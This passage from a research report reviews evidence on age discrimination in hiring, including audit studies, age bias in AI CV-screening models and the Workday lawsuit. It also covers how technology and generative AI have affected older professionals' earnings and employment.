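| Young applicant | 16% | 84% |
| Older applicant | 25% | 75% |

The same employer seems to favor older applicants when the fictitious CVs are weak, since more of them might be much better than they look on paper, and to discriminate against them when the CVs are strong. A researcher who doesn't know how the fictitious CVs compare with the real ones can't tell which way the result is biased.

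The experiment used a solution that Neumark had proposed in 2012. Half of the sets of CVs included extra skills, such as a college degree, fluent Spanish or a faster typing speed. If a degree adds 5 points, it shifts a young applicant by half of the young group's hidden spread, but an older applicant by only a third of the older group's. The larger a group's hidden spread, the less any visible skill changes its callbacks. The researchers can therefore work out the ratio of the two spreads by comparing how much the same skills helped each age group, and then estimate γ by itself.

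| Gap in callbacks, ages 64–66 against 29–31 (percentage points) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative jobs, women | −6.7 | −5.4 |
| Sales, women | −9.3 | −16.1 |
| Sales, men | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| Security, men | −2.8 | −5.8 |
| Janitors, men | −6.2 | −15.3 |

The gap remains for women in both kinds of job. For men it disappears in sales and is only marginally significant in security. The large figure for janitors partly reflects the short work histories. With full careers only, it falls by half and is no longer statistically significant. Neumark and colleagues conclude that the evidence of discrimination is robust for women but unclear for men, who may still face it.

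The correction assumes that employers value at least one of the skills equally in young and old applicants. Nobody can check this, and a degree from 1972 may impress employers less than one from 2007. The correction also works only if the skills noticeably change callbacks. In sales they hardly did, so the corrected figures for men and women there are based on the least information. The administrative result is more secure. When the economists left out job ads that looked like spam, the corrected gap there grew to 8.1 points.

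### Other experiments

Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2015) sent out applications from experienced, college-educated women for administrative support jobs. Women aged 55 to 58 got fewer callbacks than women aged 35 to 42. How long an applicant had been unemployed made no difference, so age was a bigger obstacle than long unemployment. This finding is relevant to displaced workers, though many of these women could have done much higher-level work.

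Callbacks may begin to decline long before 50. Carlsson and Eriksson (2019) sent over 6,000 applications to Swedish employers, with applicants aged 35 to 70. Callbacks fell noticeably from the early forties, and more steeply for women, according to *Ageism in hiring*, a summary by Develop Diverse, a company that sells services to recruiters.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran one of the largest experiments on hiring discrimination, sending more than 83,000 applications to big US employers (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name*). It is best known for its findings on race, which showed that discrimination varied greatly from firm to firm. The experiment also varied age, but it compared only applicants over and under 40, so it can't show how employers treat a 58-year-old in particular.

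Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, combined 306 experiments published between 2005 and 2020, covering ten grounds for discrimination and over 900,000 applications. Older applicants fared at least as badly as ethnic minorities, and worse in Europe than in the United States. In the version published in 2023, older applicants received on average 34 percent fewer positive replies than younger ones. This average excludes the Swedish study because its callback data were missing, so that study is separate evidence for the same conclusion.

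Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, reanalyzed 283 audit studies and found that discrimination against older applicants rises with unemployment. This could partly explain why Davis and von Wachter found much larger earnings losses among people displaced in recessions. An older professional would therefore have a worse chance of being hired if AI displaced many people at once than if it displaced a few in a strong job market.

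### Prejudice or guesswork?

An employer might reject an older applicant out of prejudice, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or the employer might judge the applicant by beliefs about older people in general, for example that they are often ill, struggle with computers, expect high pay or will soon retire. Economists call this statistical discrimination. US law bans both, but the difference matters because better information about an applicant can correct an employer's assumptions but can do little about prejudice.

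Callback rates alone don't separate the two. Neumark and colleagues looked for signs that particular guesses explained their results:

- **Retirement.** Older workers are less likely to leave than younger ones. In early 2015, 9.9 percent of US workers aged 55 to 64 left their employer during the quarter, compared with 18.7 percent of those aged 25 to 34. Among people who had just started a job, the same share of both groups, 36.4 percent, were out of work within a year.
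- **Computer skills.** Listing software skills helped older applicants for administrative jobs more than younger ones, by 3.4 percentage points. That fits a belief that older people lack such skills, but the age gap in the same calculation was 9 points.
- **A stalled career.** Employers might wonder why a 65-year-old is still applying for junior work. Some of the CVs showed a rise to better jobs and then a step down, as many people take before retiring. These got no more callbacks than the others.

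The three economists think this makes prejudice the more likely explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it. Their reasoning applies less well to professionals. If a firm needs three years to train a new actuary, a likely retirement at 65 is a real cost. Pay expectations may also matter more. The analyst in the earlier example earned $105,000 at 55 for work worth $90,000 to any other bank, and a recruiter may assume that someone in that position would refuse $90,000. No experiment described here tests that guess.

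It is also unclear why women face a larger penalty. Neumark and colleagues suggest that employers care more about women's appearance and judge signs of aging more harshly in women. They also point out that US law treats age and sex discrimination separately, which makes it hard for an older woman to bring a claim based on both.

### Job ads that deter older people

Audit studies measure only how employers respond to applications, so they miss people who never apply. US rules forbid job ads from using phrases such as "recent college graduate" that deter older applicants, but employers can still hint that they prefer younger ones. In an earlier study, Burn and others analyzed the ads from the 40,000-application experiment and found that employers who discriminated were more likely to use language close to common stereotypes about age.

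Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022), in *Help Really Wanted?*, posted fictitious ads for administrative assistants, retail staff and security guards and studied the real people who applied. Some ads, chosen at random, contained phrases about communication, physical ability or technology that a machine-learning program had rated as close to age stereotypes. Ads with one such phrase on each theme drew applicants who were 2.5 years younger on average, and more strongly worded ads had larger effects. The drop in applications began at around age 40.

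The phrases in the ads asked for slightly more skill, but Burn and colleagues argue that older people could meet the requirements about as easily as younger ones. They estimate that the wording reduces the hiring of older workers almost as much as direct discrimination does. That estimate comes from ads designed to contain the phrases, and nobody knows how many real ads do. The wording may also protect employers legally, because courts usually compare the people hired with the people who applied, so a firm that discourages older people from applying can seem fair.

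The company CareFusion advertised for a lawyer with "3 to 7 years (no more than 7 years)" of relevant experience, a limit that few lawyers over 50 could meet. An applicant sued and lost because the court held that the 1967 Act does not let job applicants sue over a rule merely because it affects older people more.

### How much is known about senior professionals?

Very little of this evidence concerns managers, engineers or analysts. Neumark, Burn and Button (2017), in *Age Discrimination and Hiring of Older Workers*, explain that researchers avoid high-skilled jobs because employers are more likely to know the applicants, and so to spot a fictitious one. Senior people also often find work through former colleagues or recruiters, which fictitious applicants don't have.

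The bias could go either way. Long experience is worth more in a finance director than in a cashier, which should help older candidates. But senior hires are expensive, and employers may want many years of work in return. Neumark and colleagues also chose occupations that hire relatively many older people, so discrimination could be worse in occupations that hire few.

Studies of real applications don't have to invent a believable executive. In *Prime Years, Hidden Bias*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 million applications on a large Chinese job platform, comparing applicants with others just one year younger or older, whose experience would be nearly the same. This largely controls for experience. The chance of being hired fell after 30, most strongly between 35 and 50, and the decline began earlier for women. But age was not randomly assigned, and Chinese employers may differ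 from American ones, so the study is better evidence that the penalty can start early than that it is equally large elsewhere.

### AI systems that choose between CVs

Employers increasingly use AI to sort applications, and researchers can test AI far more cheaply than they can test people. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested language models on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, which makes the study closer to professional hiring than most audit studies. They gave the models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to call for an interview. They changed the graduation date on one profile to make that candidate either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old.

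Researchers tested ten models from different developers, each in two versions: a base version trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version trained further to be a usable assistant. All ten post-trained models favored younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training generally increased the bias, by 3.6 points on average, but also made the models better at matching skills to the job. In one family of models, the evidence suggested that the increase came from the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

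An applicant whom one human recruiter rejects for being old may do better at the next firm, but firms that use the same or similar AI models may all reject the same person. Bone and colleagues therefore counted how often at least nine of the ten models would reject the same candidate, which happened to 20.1 percent of the older candidates and 14.5 percent of the younger ones.

The test changed only the name and the graduation date, so the 55-year-old apparently listed no more experience than the 30-year-old, a problem that Neumark and colleagues tried to avoid. The profiles were also short, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip, so employers may well use stronger ones.

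In *BiasLab* (2026), by contrast, nine of ten models leaned toward older workers when asked whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write and then score tens of thousands of CVs. According to Walsh, writing for the University of California, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave older men higher ratings. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 mostly declined to make a hiring choice based on age.

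These results don't necessarily conflict. A model, like a person, can reject a plainly ageist statement and still pick the younger of two candidates when age appears only as a graduation date. Employers ask AI to assess applicants, not to give opinions about age, so the test by Bone and colleagues is the most relevant, despite its flaws. The direction of bias can also change with new models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly? (2026)* reports that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white applicants, while later models favored Black applicants or neither group. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about bias in later models.

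### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of these systems is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the federal court in Northern California provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

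Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to break up the age group and refuse the broader classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group.

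The hearing is due on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, the 15,000 people would have to sue one by one, which few could afford. No court has yet decided whether the software treated older applicants worse. So far, the case shows only that applicants can bring such a claim against a software company.

### Do AI skills on a CV make up for age?

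If employers reject older applicants partly because they assume older people can't use new technology, evidence of AI skills should help. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested this. In August and September 2025, 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, saw pairs of fictitious CVs for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. They were asked which candidate they would rather interview. In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32.

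When the older candidate had no AI skills, the recruiters chose them about 30 percent of the time for graphic design, 35 percent for office work and 38 percent for software engineering. When the older candidate had an AI certificate from a company or a university, the share rose to roughly 50 percent, an even chance, in office work and close to that in software engineering. It rose much less in graphic design, where many recruiters disliked the use of AI. Listing AI skills without a certificate helped older software engineers at least as much as a certificate did, so they may have little reason to pay for one.

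This experiment is some of the best evidence that part of the age penalty comes from employers' guesses about applicants' skills, and it includes a professional job. But the younger candidate in each pair had no AI skills to list. AI skills also raised the chance of an interview among candidates of similar age, so a 32-year-old who listed them would probably regain much of the advantage. The experiment shows that a 60-year-old with AI skills can compete with a younger person without them, but not that the skills remove the age penalty.

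The recruiters were also answering a survey, with no job to fill, and the older candidates had only about as many years of relevant experience as the younger ones. A real 60-year-old engineer might have 35 years of experience. Experiments on age have had the most trouble determining whether such a long record helps or hurts an applicant.

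## Are losses larger when technology removes the job?

Losses are usually larger. In the United States and Germany, people displaced from occupations that technology was changing lost more earnings than people displaced from stable ones. Much of the extra loss came from leaving the old occupation or finding no work at all. Technology also lowered the earnings of some people who kept their jobs, especially older and well-paid workers. All of this evidence concerns software and automation that predate generative AI, and most of it is about technology that changed an occupation without eliminating it.

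### Rising software requirements

Huckfeldt found that earnings losses fall mainly on people who move to a lower-skilled occupation. One reason they don't return to their old occupation may be that it now requires skills they lack. Braxton and Taska tested this in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), using data from nearly all US online job ads.

Braxton and Taska (2022) calculated the share of each occupation's job ads that asked for computer or software skills in 2007 and in 2017. They treat the increase, in percentage points, as a measure of technological change. They report in the online appendix that these requirements rose most in protective services, architecture and engineering, and business and finance, and least in transportation and food service. The increases were larger in occupations with more graduates and older workforces.

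Braxton and Taska then matched this measure to the US Displaced Worker Supplement. In simplified notation, they estimated

Δln(*y*) = α + β*S* + controls + error

where Δln(*y*) is the change in a displaced worker's log earnings and *S* is the rise in software requirements in the old occupation, in standard deviations. Across 6,742 displaced workers, β was −0.0345. Someone from an occupation where requirements had risen by one standard deviation more than average therefore lost about 3.4 percent more, or $3,400 on a salary of $100,000.

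Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to occupations that still used their old ones but paid less. Among workers who changed occupation, nearly 80 percent of the most exposed went to one with lower software requirements, compared with about 30 percent of the least exposed.

Braxton and Taska explain the result with a simple model. Suppose that financial analysts earn $100,000, and then banks start to hire only analysts who can use a new system, at $110,000. Analysts who don't know the system keep their old jobs at the old pay. If they are out of work, though, the best they can get is $80,000 in another occupation. Let π be the share of laid-off analysts who can't meet the new requirement. Their average pay after the layoff is

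$80,000 × π + $110,000 × (1 − π)

which is below $100,000 whenever π is more than one-third. If half of them fall short, the average is $95,000. In general, the average worker loses when π > γ / (η + γ), where γ is the raise for keeping up and η is the pay cut for falling behind. Here γ is $10,000 and η is $20,000.

The same technology can therefore raise pay in an occupation and increase the earnings a worker loses after a layoff. Consistent with this, average earnings grew faster in occupations with larger increases in software requirements, and these occupations neither grew nor shrank as a share of employment. The 45 percent thus mostly measures how technology changed jobs, and it provides little evidence about what happens when technology eliminates an occupation.

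The extra loss was almost identical for workers aged 25 to 44 and those aged 45 to 65, and for people with more and less education. It was also about the same for people who had been out of work for seven weeks or less and those who had searched longer. Braxton and Taska conclude that workers had been falling behind while still in their old jobs. An analyst could fall behind for years without any change in salary and discover it only after a layoff.

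Increases in requirements for social or manual skills did not raise the losses, which supports the idea that software was responsible. But the calculation uses workers' earnings after the job loss, so it leaves out people who did not return to work. The Supplement also lacks a comparison group, and since pay was rising faster in the most exposed occupations, the true gap may be larger than measured.

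### Changing tasks in Germany

In the preliminary draft *This Job Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ivanov (2024) asks a similar question about workplace closures in West Germany between 1979 and 2010. The study includes people without work and measures what workers did on the job instead of what employers asked for in job ads.

The information on tasks comes from a large government survey that asked people to choose their main activity from a list, such as repairing, selling or analyzing. Ivanov used it to calculate how far each worker's occupation had changed between the year they entered it and the year before they lost the job:

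*D* = 1 − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ*q*′ⱼ / √(Σⱼ *q*ⱼ² × Σⱼ *q*′ⱼ²)

Here *q*ⱼ is the share of people in the occupation whose main task was *j* at the start, and *q*′ⱼ is the share at the end. *D* is 0 if the mix of tasks stayed the same and 1 if the occupation changed completely. Suppose 80 percent of an occupation's workers mainly did calculations and 20 percent mainly advised clients, and the split later became 70 to 30. Then *D* is 0.013, the average for the most exposed quarter of displaced workers. Even this group had therefore seen only a modest shift in main tasks, though the survey does not capture changes in their other tasks.

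Workers whose occupations had changed a lot had also worked in them longer and earned more, so they might have lost more in any closure. Ivanov therefore used a triple-differences design. He compared the exposure groups among displaced workers and again among workers who kept their jobs, then subtracted the second gap from the first.

| Change in the occupation's tasks | Extra earnings loss per year, in 1995 euros | Extra loss relative to the least exposed group |
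|---|---|---|
| Middle half of displaced workers | about €2,100 | 44% |
| Most exposed quarter | about €4,400 | 91% |

The comparison group is the quarter of workers whose occupations had hardly changed, and losses are averaged over about six years after the closure. Lower employment explains about half of the extra loss. People in the most exposed group were 7 percentage points less likely to have a job than they would have been with little task change. Those who found work in their old occupation lost only about €840 a year more than the comparison group. The extra loss was about twice as large for people who changed occupation, but this estimate is very imprecise.

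Age mattered much more here than in the US study. In the most exposed group, the extra loss was about €4,900 a year for workers aged 41 or over and about €2,000 for younger ones. Most of the difference from Braxton and Taska's result probably arises because this study includes people without work, and older workers' main difficulty, as in the Austrian closures, was finding work at all.

Ivanov's result depends on how far back the change in tasks is measured. When it was measured over the ten years before the closure, rather than since each worker entered the occupation, the extra earnings loss was smaller and the effect on employment largely disappeared. Part of the original penalty may therefore reflect long service in one occupation, which is more common among older people. The sample also doesn't closely resemble today's professionals, since about 65 percent of the most exposed group had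 manufacturing occupations and fewer than 7 percent had a university degree.

### Losses without a layoff

Technology can also reduce the earnings of people whose employer never announces a layoff. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, followed US workers in exposed occupations whether or not they lost their jobs. Their method, in the version they revised in 2025, has four steps:

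1. They had the language model GPT-4 sort the tasks in a government dictionary of occupations into routine and non-routine. It classified about 62 percent as routine.
2. They identified breakthrough patents, the tenth that best combined being unlike earlier patents with being similar to later ones.
3. They compared the wording of each breakthrough with the routine and non-routine tasks of each occupation, and kept only the closest fifth of the matches.
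4. They added up the matches by occupation, industry and year, and linked the totals to the Social Security earnings records of workers aged 25 to 55, for 1981 to 2016.

A patent close to an occupation's routine tasks counts as labor-saving, because a machine or program could do that work. One close to its non-routine tasks counts as labor-augmenting, because it could make the worker more productive. In a set of slides, Kogan and colleagues match Amazon's patent for one-click buying to the routine work of order clerks, and a system for estimating construction costs to the non-routine tasks of architects. After a wave of patents like Amazon's in the 1990s, order clerks' hourly wages fell by about 20 percent relative to those of other clerical workers.

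Kogan and colleagues found that labor-saving and labor-augmenting technologies had opposite effects on whole occupations. They compared an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the median. Over ten years, higher exposure to labor-saving technology reduced an occupation's total pay in an industry by about 4.6 percent, mainly through lower employment. Higher exposure to labor-augmenting technology raised total pay by about 9.1 percent and employment by 8.3 percent. Average pay per worker hardly changed.

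But both hurt the people who already held the jobs. The next table shows how the same difference in exposure affected their earnings over the following five years. Pay rank compares workers with others in the same occupation and industry.

| Existing workers | Labor-saving technology | Labor-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35 to 45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45 to 55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
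| Lowest-paid quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile of pay | −2.3% | −2.0% |
| Top 5 percent of pay | −2.6% | −4.6% |
| No college degree | −2.0% | −1.0% |
| College degree | −2.4% | −1.6% |

Labor-saving technology reduced earnings by similar amounts at every level of education and pay, so a degree offered no protection. Labor-augmenting technology barely affected the earnings of workers under 35 and reduced those of the best-paid workers most. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills that are specific to one generation of technology. An analyst may earn more than her colleagues because she knows the bank's old systems unusually well, and she loses that advantage when the bank replaces them. New entrants to an affected occupation earned 2.4 to 4.1 percent more relative to similar existing workers. An occupation can therefore gain jobs and total pay while its most experienced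 workers lose earnings.

For an analyst who earns $100,000 and is among the top 5 percent of earners in the occupation, a 4.6 percent loss is $4,600 a year. Most people lose far more after a mass layoff, but the 4.6 percent is an average over everyone exposed, including those whose pay did not fall. Much of the loss comes from people losing their jobs, which Kogan and colleagues defined as changing employer and having earnings growth in the bottom fifth. Job loss accounts for about half of the effect of labor-saving technology, and almost three-quarters of the effect of labor-augmenting technology on the best-paid. The rest comes from people who did not lose a job in this sense but, for instance, got smaller raises.

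Workers can lose earnings without being laid off, but for top earners most of the loss comes with a change of employer. The measure cannot distinguish a layoff from a decision to take an easier job for less money. Many of these departures would also be too scattered to appear in a study of mass layoffs.

The estimates compare people in more and less exposed jobs, so they leave out benefits that all workers in an industry share. Kogan and colleagues estimate those benefits separately and find that a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's exposure to new technology raised its workers' earnings by about 2.5 percent over five years, so some exposed workers gained overall. Patent dates are also only a rough guide to when employers adopted a technology. To rule out inventors responding to conditions in a particular job market, the researchers predicted new patents from earlier breakthroughs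 in other fields. The results were similar, though the overall loss from labor-augmenting technology was no longer statistically significant. The sample stops at age 55, so it can't show what happens to a 60-year-old.

Technology that an employer buys for one group of workers can reduce the earnings of others, including experienced professionals. *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2019) uses more than eight million US ads for office support jobs from 2007 and 2010 to 2016. When firms adopted new software, they asked for more skills in these jobs and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. In areas where office support jobs used more software, total employment rose, but the share of people in those jobs fell by about 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of software use. Graduates in office support jobs earned over 3 percent more, while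 graduates in other jobs earned about 1 percent less. There was some evidence that these losses came partly from legal and business occupations, whose tasks the support staff had begun to take over.

### Occupations in decline

Few of these studies cover technology that eliminated most of an occupation. Telephone operators are one of the clearest cases, because mechanical switching let callers connect without them. According to Kogan and colleagues, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations after AT&T adopted mechanical switching in the early twentieth century. Nearly all operators were women, and many were young, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how much an older professional would lose today.

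People in a declining occupation who aren't laid off may lose little. Ivanov reports that Edin and colleagues (2019), using Swedish data, found only small cumulative earnings losses among people working in occupations that later declined. An occupation can shrink for years because employers stop replacing people who retire or leave. The difference between this result and Ivanov's own suggests that much of the cost of technological change falls on people who have to look for a new job while it is happening.

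The economist Bana compared people displaced from shrinking occupations with people displaced from shrinking industries, and found that the first group had far fewer opportunities to find work at similar pay. An accountant who loses a job at a failing steel company can do the same work for a hospital, but changing industry does not help if every employer needs fewer accountants. Ivanov also cites several studies of routine work, by Goos, Blien, Yakymovych and others, which generally found that people displaced from more routine jobs lost more.

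The most direct comparison between job losses caused by technology and other job losses comes from Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at Goldman Sachs. Their research note is known mainly through press coverage, including Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*. Mei and Rindels used long-running US government surveys of more than 20,000 people, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most and followed people who lost jobs in them.

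Over the ten years after the job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If pay of $100,000 would have grown by 20 percent over the decade without a job loss, a worker displaced by technology would end up at about $110,000 and another displaced worker at about $115,000. Workers displaced by technology also took about a month longer to find a job, and their initial pay cut was more than 3 percent larger. They often moved into more routine work that required less analysis.

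The 5-point gap is more useful because the exaggeration Krolikowski found in comparisons with never-displaced workers affects only the 10-point gap. However, people in occupations that technology was shrinking may have had weaker prospects even before they lost their jobs, which would make the 5-point estimate too high.

According to Lichtenberg, cumulative losses were about half as large for younger, college-educated and urban workers as for others displaced by technology. These workers changed occupation more readily and more often moved into analytical work. The urban advantage fits Moretti and Yi's finding that large labor markets help graduates most. A 55-year-old graduate in a city has the advantages of education and location but not youth, and the reported figures don't show how the three combine. The younger of the two birth cohorts had not yet reached 50, so the evidence about late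 careers comes only from people born in the 1950s and 1960s.

People who took a vocational or technical program within three years of losing their job had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade, although those who enroll may already be more determined or have better prospects. Compared with other displaced workers, people displaced by technology during a recession spent about three more weeks out of work, on top of the usual gap, and their risks of losing work again and of leaving the labor force were each about 5 points higher.

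## What has AI done to older professionals so far?

Older professionals in the United States have mostly kept their jobs since generative AI arrived, but those who lose a job seem to have more trouble finding another. Employment of people over 50 has grown about as fast in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, while employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties. Yet older workers in exposed occupations have become more likely to stop working than their past record would suggest, and people displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 have searched longer than other displaced workers. This evidence is direct, but it covers less than four years and does not prove that AI caused these changes.

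### Employment has held up

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed full-time workers using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. The August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using GPT-4-based task ratings like those in Manning and Aguirre's index.

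Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. The number in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

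Employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. For people aged 50 and over, it was only 0.9 points lower. The margin of error for the older group runs from about 7 points lower to 5 points higher, so a collapse is very unlikely, but a moderate loss is still possible.

Employers adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which workers left their firms fell after 2022 at every age, in both exposed and unexposed occupations, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. This is good news for a 55-year-old analyst who has a job, but less reassuring for one who has just lost a job, because hiring rates also fell at every age.

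Experience may protect people whose work AI assists instead of replacing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on the tasks people do with its AI model Claude, and separated uses in which people hand over a whole task from uses in which Claude helps them do it. Where people mostly handed tasks over, employment of the young fell, while employment of workers over 50 hardly changed. Where AI mostly helped, employment of workers over 50 grew slightly faster, by about 1.5 percent for each standard deviation of such use. The economists suggest, as a possible mechanism, that AI reproduces knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than the judgment that comes from years of practice. But in the earliest Anthropic data, heavier overall use of Claude was associated with lower employment of workers over 50. That link was no longer statistically significant in later data.

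Base pay has diverged much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, for older workers as well as younger ones. Starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in exposed occupations. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, so they could miss a fall in a senior analyst's income.

A government survey shows a similar pattern in who holds the jobs. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three AI models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. They compared occupations by how much that rating had risen. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, each additional standard deviation of increase in the rating was associated with about 8 percent fewer workers under 30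 and about 4.5 percent more college graduates aged 30 to 49. The share of full-time workers who were under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT showed no decline among young workers.

The workforce in exposed occupations has grown older, mainly because it includes fewer young people. The number of workers aged 50 to 64 did not change significantly, so the mid-career gains do not show that employers were seeking out people in their late fifties.

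### More exits from work and longer searches

The clearest warning about older workers comes from *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a 2026 brief by the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to check whether people aged 55 or over who were working at their fourth interview were still working at their last, a year later. The fourth interviews took place between January 2014 and April 2025, and the brief leaves out people whose last interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021.

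In simplified notation, they estimated

P(stopped working) = *f*(*a* × exposure + *b* × exposure × *after* + controls)

where *after* is 1 for people first observed after ChatGPT's release and 0 for earlier ones. The controls include education, pay and family circumstances. The term *a* allows for the fact that exposed jobs, which are usually better paid and less physical, already had longer careers. The term *b* measures how that difference changed after the release.

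Before ChatGPT, older workers in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than similar workers in other jobs. Afterward, most of that difference disappeared. For older computer programmers, the predicted chance of stopping work within a year rose from 8.7 to 11.1 percent. For older painters, who have little exposure to AI, it rose from 13.5 to 13.7 percent, so older programmers are still less likely to stop working than older painters. If the new rates held for five years and nobody returned to work, 56 of every 100 older programmers would still be working, compared with 63 at the old rates. For painters, the number would be 48 at either rate.

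These figures are predictions for a worker with each occupation's average characteristics, not counts of actual programmers who left. They suggest that the extra exits were mostly unwanted, because the increase was in unemployment, with no significant rise in the share of people who had stopped looking for work. That share should have risen if older professionals had mainly been retiring to avoid learning AI. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College also warns that cuts in government research spending may have hurt exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, and that hiring by AI start-ups may be hiding some of the damage.

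Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among college graduates rose by about half a percentage point for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure in their last occupation. The rise was similar in each age group. Exposed occupations were therefore gaining mid-career graduates while more graduates were also losing or leaving jobs in them.

Mei of Goldman Sachs used the US Displaced Worker Supplement to study more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks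 for those under 35. Younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

The month's delay matches what Mei and Rindels found for earlier waves of technology. Five extra weeks without pay would cost someone earning $100,000 a year about $9,600, which is small compared with the loss from a decade of lower pay. It is too early to know whether lower pay will follow, because interviewers asked about these job losses in January 2026, when only people displaced around the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The older group also starts at age 35, so the five-week figure is weak evidence about 58-year-olds. Mei's figures also include people who lost AI-exposed jobs for reasons other than AI.

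### What the California report found about age

California's unemployment claims offer a more current count of layoffs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) linked each claimant's previous occupation to its AI exposure and found no statewide surge through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of new claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017 to 2019, but the increase was not statistically significant.

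Unemployment claims rose among groups that include many professionals. People with bachelor's degrees in occupations highly exposed to AI filed about 13,000 claims in November 2022, over 22,000 in July 2023 and about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than 50 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which probably explains much of the 2023 peak but less of the higher level since then.

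The alternative headline of *New report claims AI is leading to job layoffs*, a TechRadar article about this research (Hale, 2026), describes "older, more educated tech workers" as those most at risk. The headline is right about education, but Hyman and colleagues found that unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations rose by similar proportions in every age group. The claims may still understate job loss among older people, since someone who retires after a layoff usually has no reason to file.

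The numbers have not worsened since the report. In the September 2026 update of the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was about 49,900, down from 52,200. The month's seasonally adjusted claims rose modestly, within their usual range.

### How both sets of findings can be true

Employment figures count the people who hold jobs at a given moment, so they can stay steady when more people leave work if more people also arrive. Among 1,000 programmers aged 55 or over, 87 would stop working in a year at the earlier predicted rate, and the total would stay at 1,000 if 87 others replaced them, through new hiring or by turning 55. At the later rate, 111 would stop working, but the total would still be 1,000 if employers who had cut back on beginners hired 24 additional experienced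 people.

If arrivals instead stay at 87, the total falls to about 936 after three years. That 6 percent drop is still just within the margin of error of the payroll estimate for workers over 50, so the employment figures don't rule out the brief's result even if nothing offsets the extra exits.

Departures from firms fell while exits from work rose. Both can happen at once because most measures of departures include people who leave for a better job. When hiring slows, fewer people can make such moves, so departures fall, and those who do leave are more likely to end up without a job.

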